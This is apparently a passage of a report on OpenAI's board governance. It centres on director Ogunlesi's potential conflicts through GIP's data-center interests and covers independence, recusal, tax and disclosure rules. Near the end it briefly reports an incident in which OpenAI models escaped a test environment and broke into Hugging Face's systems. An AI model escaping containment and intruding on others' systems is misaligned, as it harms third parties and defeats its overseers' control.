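Searches found no public response from OpenAI or Ogunlesi to the specific complaint about him. OpenAI's main argument for having him on the board is his expertise in infrastructure and finance, which it cited when appointing him, before the watchdogs published their criticism. It also calls him an independent director but has not explained how it weighed his work for GIP. The other replies below are general arguments a defender could make.

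His expertise is valuable because someone who buys and finances data centers for a living can tell whether a rent is too high, whether a power connection will arrive on time and which risks a landlord is trying to pass to the tenant. A single correction to a contract of this size could save OpenAI more than a slightly too optimistic director could plausibly cost it. OpenAI could hire a consultant instead. Many consultants in this field also earn fees from building and financing data centers, but a consultant would not have a vote on both of OpenAI's boards.

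Many companies appoint active executives from related industries to their boards, and the law generally lets them serve if they handle conflicts properly. Excluding everyone with a stake in AI, energy or finance would leave OpenAI with few candidates who understood its largest expense. These points are a good answer to the claim that Ogunlesi's appointment was improper in itself. They are less persuasive as a defense of the whole board, because directors can more easily outvote one colleague with an interest in the industry than six with various commercial ties.

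Defenders can also point out that a general interest in a sector differs from an interest in a particular deal. A bank director who owns a house benefits from low mortgage rates, but nobody would ask him to leave the board for that reason. Ogunlesi's interest is much larger and more concentrated than a homeowner's, and OpenAI is a large enough customer to affect the market he invests in. His position is somewhere between the homeowner's and that of a director who votes on a deal in which he has a stake.

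Recusal is an effective remedy for a particular deal. OpenAI has used it with Helion, where Altman and Brockman disclosed their interests and did not vote, according to trial testimony reported by Local News Matters (2026). Ogunlesi could do the same if OpenAI considered a lease from Aligned, and the other directors could compare the terms with competing offers. This would work only if someone tracked what GIP owned and checked where OpenAI's cloud suppliers rented space.

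Recusal is much less useful for decisions about how much computing power to buy. These decisions affect OpenAI's budget, fundraising and plans for new models, so Ogunlesi would have to miss a large part of the board's work, including the discussions OpenAI said it wanted his advice on. The board could instead let him advise on sites and prices while directors without a stake in data centers decide how much to spend overall. OpenAI has not said whether it does anything like this.

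## The rules on independence, disclosure and recusal

OpenAI's earlier rules, announced in 2019 when it created a for-profit partnership called OpenAI LP, allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

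That rule dealt with directors who might favor OpenAI's profits over its mission. It did not apply to a director who owned part of a supplier but no part of OpenAI, however much of the supplier's profit he was due. If the board had treated a huge data center lease as a conflict between investors and mission, the rule would have taken the vote from directors with OpenAI stakes, who would gain from a low rent, and left it with a director who had a stake in the landlord and would gain from a high rent.

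The partnership no longer exists, and the restructuring agreements that set the conditions for OpenAI's October 2025 reorganization have no equivalent voting rule. They rely on conflict policies, independent directors and public reports, alongside the general law on directors' interests. Suppose, for example, that OpenAI Group wants to lease a data center for $1 billion a year from a company that a GIP fund owns.

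### Disclosing the interest

Ogunlesi would first have to tell the other directors about GIP's stake. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI organizations, disinterested directors can protect a deal from a challenge over a colleague's interest by approving it, but only if they know the material facts. Besides GIP's involvement, they would need to know which fund owned the landlord, what share of its profits Ogunlesi could receive and whether he had put his own money into it. BlackRock does not publish these details, so the board would rely on Ogunlesi to disclose them.

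In January 2024, WIRED reported that OpenAI refused to give it the company's conflict of interest rules, although OpenAI had told the tax authorities since its founding that anyone could see them. In March 2024, after a review of Altman's dismissal, OpenAI announced that its board had strengthened its conflict of interest policy, adopted new governance guidelines and created more committees. In the memorandum signed with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI promised "robust" conflict of interest policies, but the memorandum does not define "robust" or require OpenAI to publish the policies. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the policy's details were still undisclosed.

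The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 were worried by how little they knew about his investments, according to press reports cited by the House Oversight Committee. The new board reportedly set up an audit committee, which could check OpenAI's contracts against GIP's holdings, but whether it does so is not public.

### Ruling on independence

OpenAI promised California that a majority of OpenAI Group's directors would be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and they must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment." The word "could" makes the standard strict on paper, but the Group's board decides who meets it, so directors rule on themselves and their colleagues.

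OpenAI Group has nine voting directors, so at least five must be independent. Altman cannot be one of them because he is an employee. If the board decided that Ogunlesi was not independent either, up to seven independent directors would remain, enough for OpenAI to keep its promise. OpenAI would break the promise only if the board also disqualified directors whose companies buy OpenAI's products. If the board disqualified everyone with a commercial tie, three independent directors would remain.

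Such a ruling would mainly affect Ogunlesi's committee work. OpenAI promised to set up Audit & Risk, Compensation, and Nominating & Governance committees at OpenAI Group, each made up entirely of independent directors. His financial expertise would be most useful on Audit & Risk, but that committee would also be a natural place to review a conflict like his. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the three committees exist or of who sits on them.

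*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that OpenAI's website listed Ogunlesi among the nonprofit's independent directors. The list also included Kolter, who is not a director of OpenAI Group, so it does not record the ruling on independence that the Group's board must make. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish that ruling and the standard used to reach it.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq have more precise tests, which would apply to OpenAI Group only if it listed its shares. On the NYSE, a director is not independent if he works for a company that received more than $1 million or 2% of its own revenue, whichever is greater, from the listed company in any of the past three years. Nasdaq's limit is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater. It applies to directors who are executives, partners or controlling shareholders of the recipient.

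The result for the hypothetical lease would depend on who counts as receiving the rent. BlackRock's revenue was about $24 billion in 2025, so the limits would be about $480 million on the NYSE and $1.2 billion on Nasdaq. If the $1 billion rent counted as a payment to BlackRock, Ogunlesi would fail the NYSE's test and pass Nasdaq's. But OpenAI would pay the rent to the data center company, and if Ogunlesi held no job there, he might pass both payment tests whatever the amount. The board would still have to decide, under a general standard that both exchanges have, whether his ties to the landlord were too close, and his carried interest would be the best reason to say that they were.

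If OpenAI listed its shares, it might not need a majority of independent directors. Both exchanges exempt a company from that rule if one shareholder controls more than half of the votes for directors, and the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors. The company would still need an independent audit committee. For the rest of the board, the promise to California could matter more than the exchange's rules.

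### Recusal

Delaware law does not require a director with an interest in a deal to withdraw. The deal can be valid even if he attends the meeting and votes, provided enough disinterested directors approve it. OpenAI's policy would therefore have to specify who decides on recusal and whether it covers the discussion and the papers as well as the vote. Access to the papers matters in a lease negotiation because, if Ogunlesi saw rival landlords' offers, he would know how little GIP's company had to concede to win.

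Altman's conflict of interest over Helion is partly comparable to Ogunlesi's. Besides recusing himself from OpenAI's deal with Helion, Altman left Helion's board in March, a Helion spokesperson told GeekWire. That ended his duty of loyalty to the company, but his shares still gave him a financial interest in it. Ogunlesi would find it difficult even to end his competing duties, because they come from his main job.

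The chipmaker Cerebras would be a closer comparison, because it sells computing to OpenAI. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published about a year after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all had personal stakes in Cerebras. The review calls this part of a pattern of self-dealing, which is an accusation rather than a legal finding. D'Angelo, like Ogunlesi, is an outside director, so a record of whether he voted on the contract would show how OpenAI treats an outside director with a stake in a supplier.

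Searches found no record of Ogunlesi recusing himself from any OpenAI decision, but boards rarely publish their minutes. If no GIP company has sought OpenAI's business, he may never have needed to recuse himself.

### Approval by the other directors

If Ogunlesi withdrew, eight voting directors would remain on OpenAI Group's board. Under Delaware law, they could protect the lease from a challenge over his interest by approving it in good faith and with knowledge of the facts. If they did not, OpenAI could still defend the lease by showing that its terms were fair.

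A director is generally interested in a deal if he would gain something that shareholders as a whole would not, and the gain is large enough to be expected to affect his judgment. A claim on the profits of the fund that owned the landlord would almost certainly qualify. Rent that reached the fund through a cloud supplier might also qualify if Ogunlesi knew about it. A general rise in the value of data centers probably would not qualify.

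The federal tax on excess benefits to a charity's insiders covers Ogunlesi because he is a voting member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A lease at market rent would not trigger it. If OpenAI Group paid $1.1 billion a year for a building with a market rent of $1 billion, the IRS could examine whether part of the extra $100 million benefited him.

OpenAI Group would sign the lease, so the IRS would first have to show that the charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the Group. Its power to appoint all the Group's directors supports that view, although it owned only about 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed. The landlord would also not automatically count as an insider, because a company generally does so only if insiders control more than 35% of it.

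If a charity's directors without a conflict approve a deal in advance, compare it with similar ones and record their reasons at the time, the IRS presumes that the price is fair unless it can produce evidence to the contrary. A properly handled recusal would therefore help OpenAI under both Delaware law and the tax rules.

The Foundation would not have a separate vote on the lease. Its memorandum with California lists six kinds of action for which OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval, including selling material assets and amending the Group's governance guidelines, but not renting a data center. The Foundation could remove the Group's directors if it disliked the deal, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board.

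OpenAI's promise of a second nonprofit-only director reduced this overlap slightly. California's wording calls for a "current" nonprofit director. If "current" meant a director serving in October 2025, when the parties signed, Christiano would not qualify, because he joined 11 months later. In that case, one of the existing directors, possibly Ogunlesi, would have had to leave the Group's board.

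The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) described the requirement without the word "current," and Christiano clearly qualifies under that wording. He also qualifies under California's wording if "current" means serving at the deadline, which is the more natural reading of a promise about the board's future membership. The OpenAI Foundation linked his appointment to its commitments to the two states, and the *OpenAI Report Card* accepted that the appointment met the requirement. As an observer, Christiano could raise concerns about a GIP lease at the Group's board meetings but could not vote against it.

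OpenAI also agreed to give annual training to directors who sit on both boards, to remind them that their duties are to the mission and not to private interests. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give this training. It could help Ogunlesi recognize a conflict, but his colleagues would not learn from it what GIP owns.

### Is a data center contract a safety decision?

The restructuring agreements set a much stricter rule for safety and security issues. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when deciding these issues, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest."

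Most terms of a data center lease would probably fall outside this rule, because rent, length and financial guarantees are commercial matters, and the safety committee's authority concerns how OpenAI develops and releases models. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* called it unfortunate that the rule did not explicitly cover other decisions in which commercial interests might conflict with the mission, such as lobbying. Buying computing capacity is another such decision.

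Some contract terms could still be security issues. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its Astra models, which it thought might have dangerous hacking abilities, until it could move the work to systems with stricter security. If OpenAI leased a data center for such work, the directors would have to consider only the mission when deciding how to protect the models from theft, even if better protection cost more. They could then negotiate the rent as usual.

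It is less clear whether the rule covers how much computing OpenAI buys. More computing can help the company build dangerous models sooner, so a very large order could affect safety. But if every large order counted as a safety issue, the rule would cover much of OpenAI's budget, which the company probably did not intend when it agreed to the wording. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security."

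Even if the rule applied to a lease, it would add little protection against Ogunlesi's interest in GIP, because his duty of loyalty already forbids him to favor GIP at OpenAI's expense. The rule does not take away any director's vote, and it makes more difference to directors with no outside interest, who could otherwise take shareholders' profits into account.

### Public reporting

OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain asked it to name the independent directors and committee members in the first report and to explain how directors had handled conflicting loyalties. California's wording requires none of this, so a report could comply without mentioning conflicts of interest. The first report was due around late October 2026, counting from the restructuring, but searches found no sign that OpenAI had published it.

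| OpenAI's commitment | Not For Private Gain's finding in September 2026 | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of independent directors | Potentially noncompliant, because most directors have commercial ties | No published ruling found |
| Conflict policy and three independent committees | Uncertain, because the details and members are undisclosed | No disclosure found |
| Annual training for directors on both boards | Presumed compliant | No confirmation found |
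| Second nonprofit-only director | To be determined | Christiano appointed |
| Only the mission counts on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | California is investigating the Hugging Face incident |
| Annual public report | To be determined | No report found |

The finding on safety and security followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. That finding has no known connection to Ogunlesi. The findings on independence and the conflict policy concern him directly and are mostly about missing information. The campaign did not show that OpenAI lacks a conflict policy or that its board has ignored one.

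The Foundation's tax return for 2025 will be the first to cover Ogunlesi's time on the board. Charities must report certain business dealings with insiders on these returns, but a lease that OpenAI Group signed might not appear because the return covers the charity's own dealings.

A stock market listing would require much fuller disclosure. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that OpenAI had submitted its plans privately. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews such a draft first, and the company must publish its filing at least 15 days before marketing the shares to investors. Searches found no public version of the filing.

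Once public, the filing would have to list deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director had a material interest, going back about three financial years. If OpenAI listed in 2027, that would cover Ogunlesi's whole time on the board. The rules exempt a director whose only connection to the other company is a seat on its board or a stake of less than 10%. Ogunlesi runs GIP and shares in its funds' profits, so OpenAI would probably have to disclose a lease with a company GIP owned, along with the approximate value of his interest. OpenAI would be less likely to have to disclose rent that passed through a cloud supplier, because its own contract would be with the supplier.

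OpenAI would also have to describe its policy for approving such deals and name the directors its board considers independent. For each one, it would have to describe the types of outside relationships the board weighed, which could include Ogunlesi's work for GIP even if OpenAI had never rented from a GIP company.
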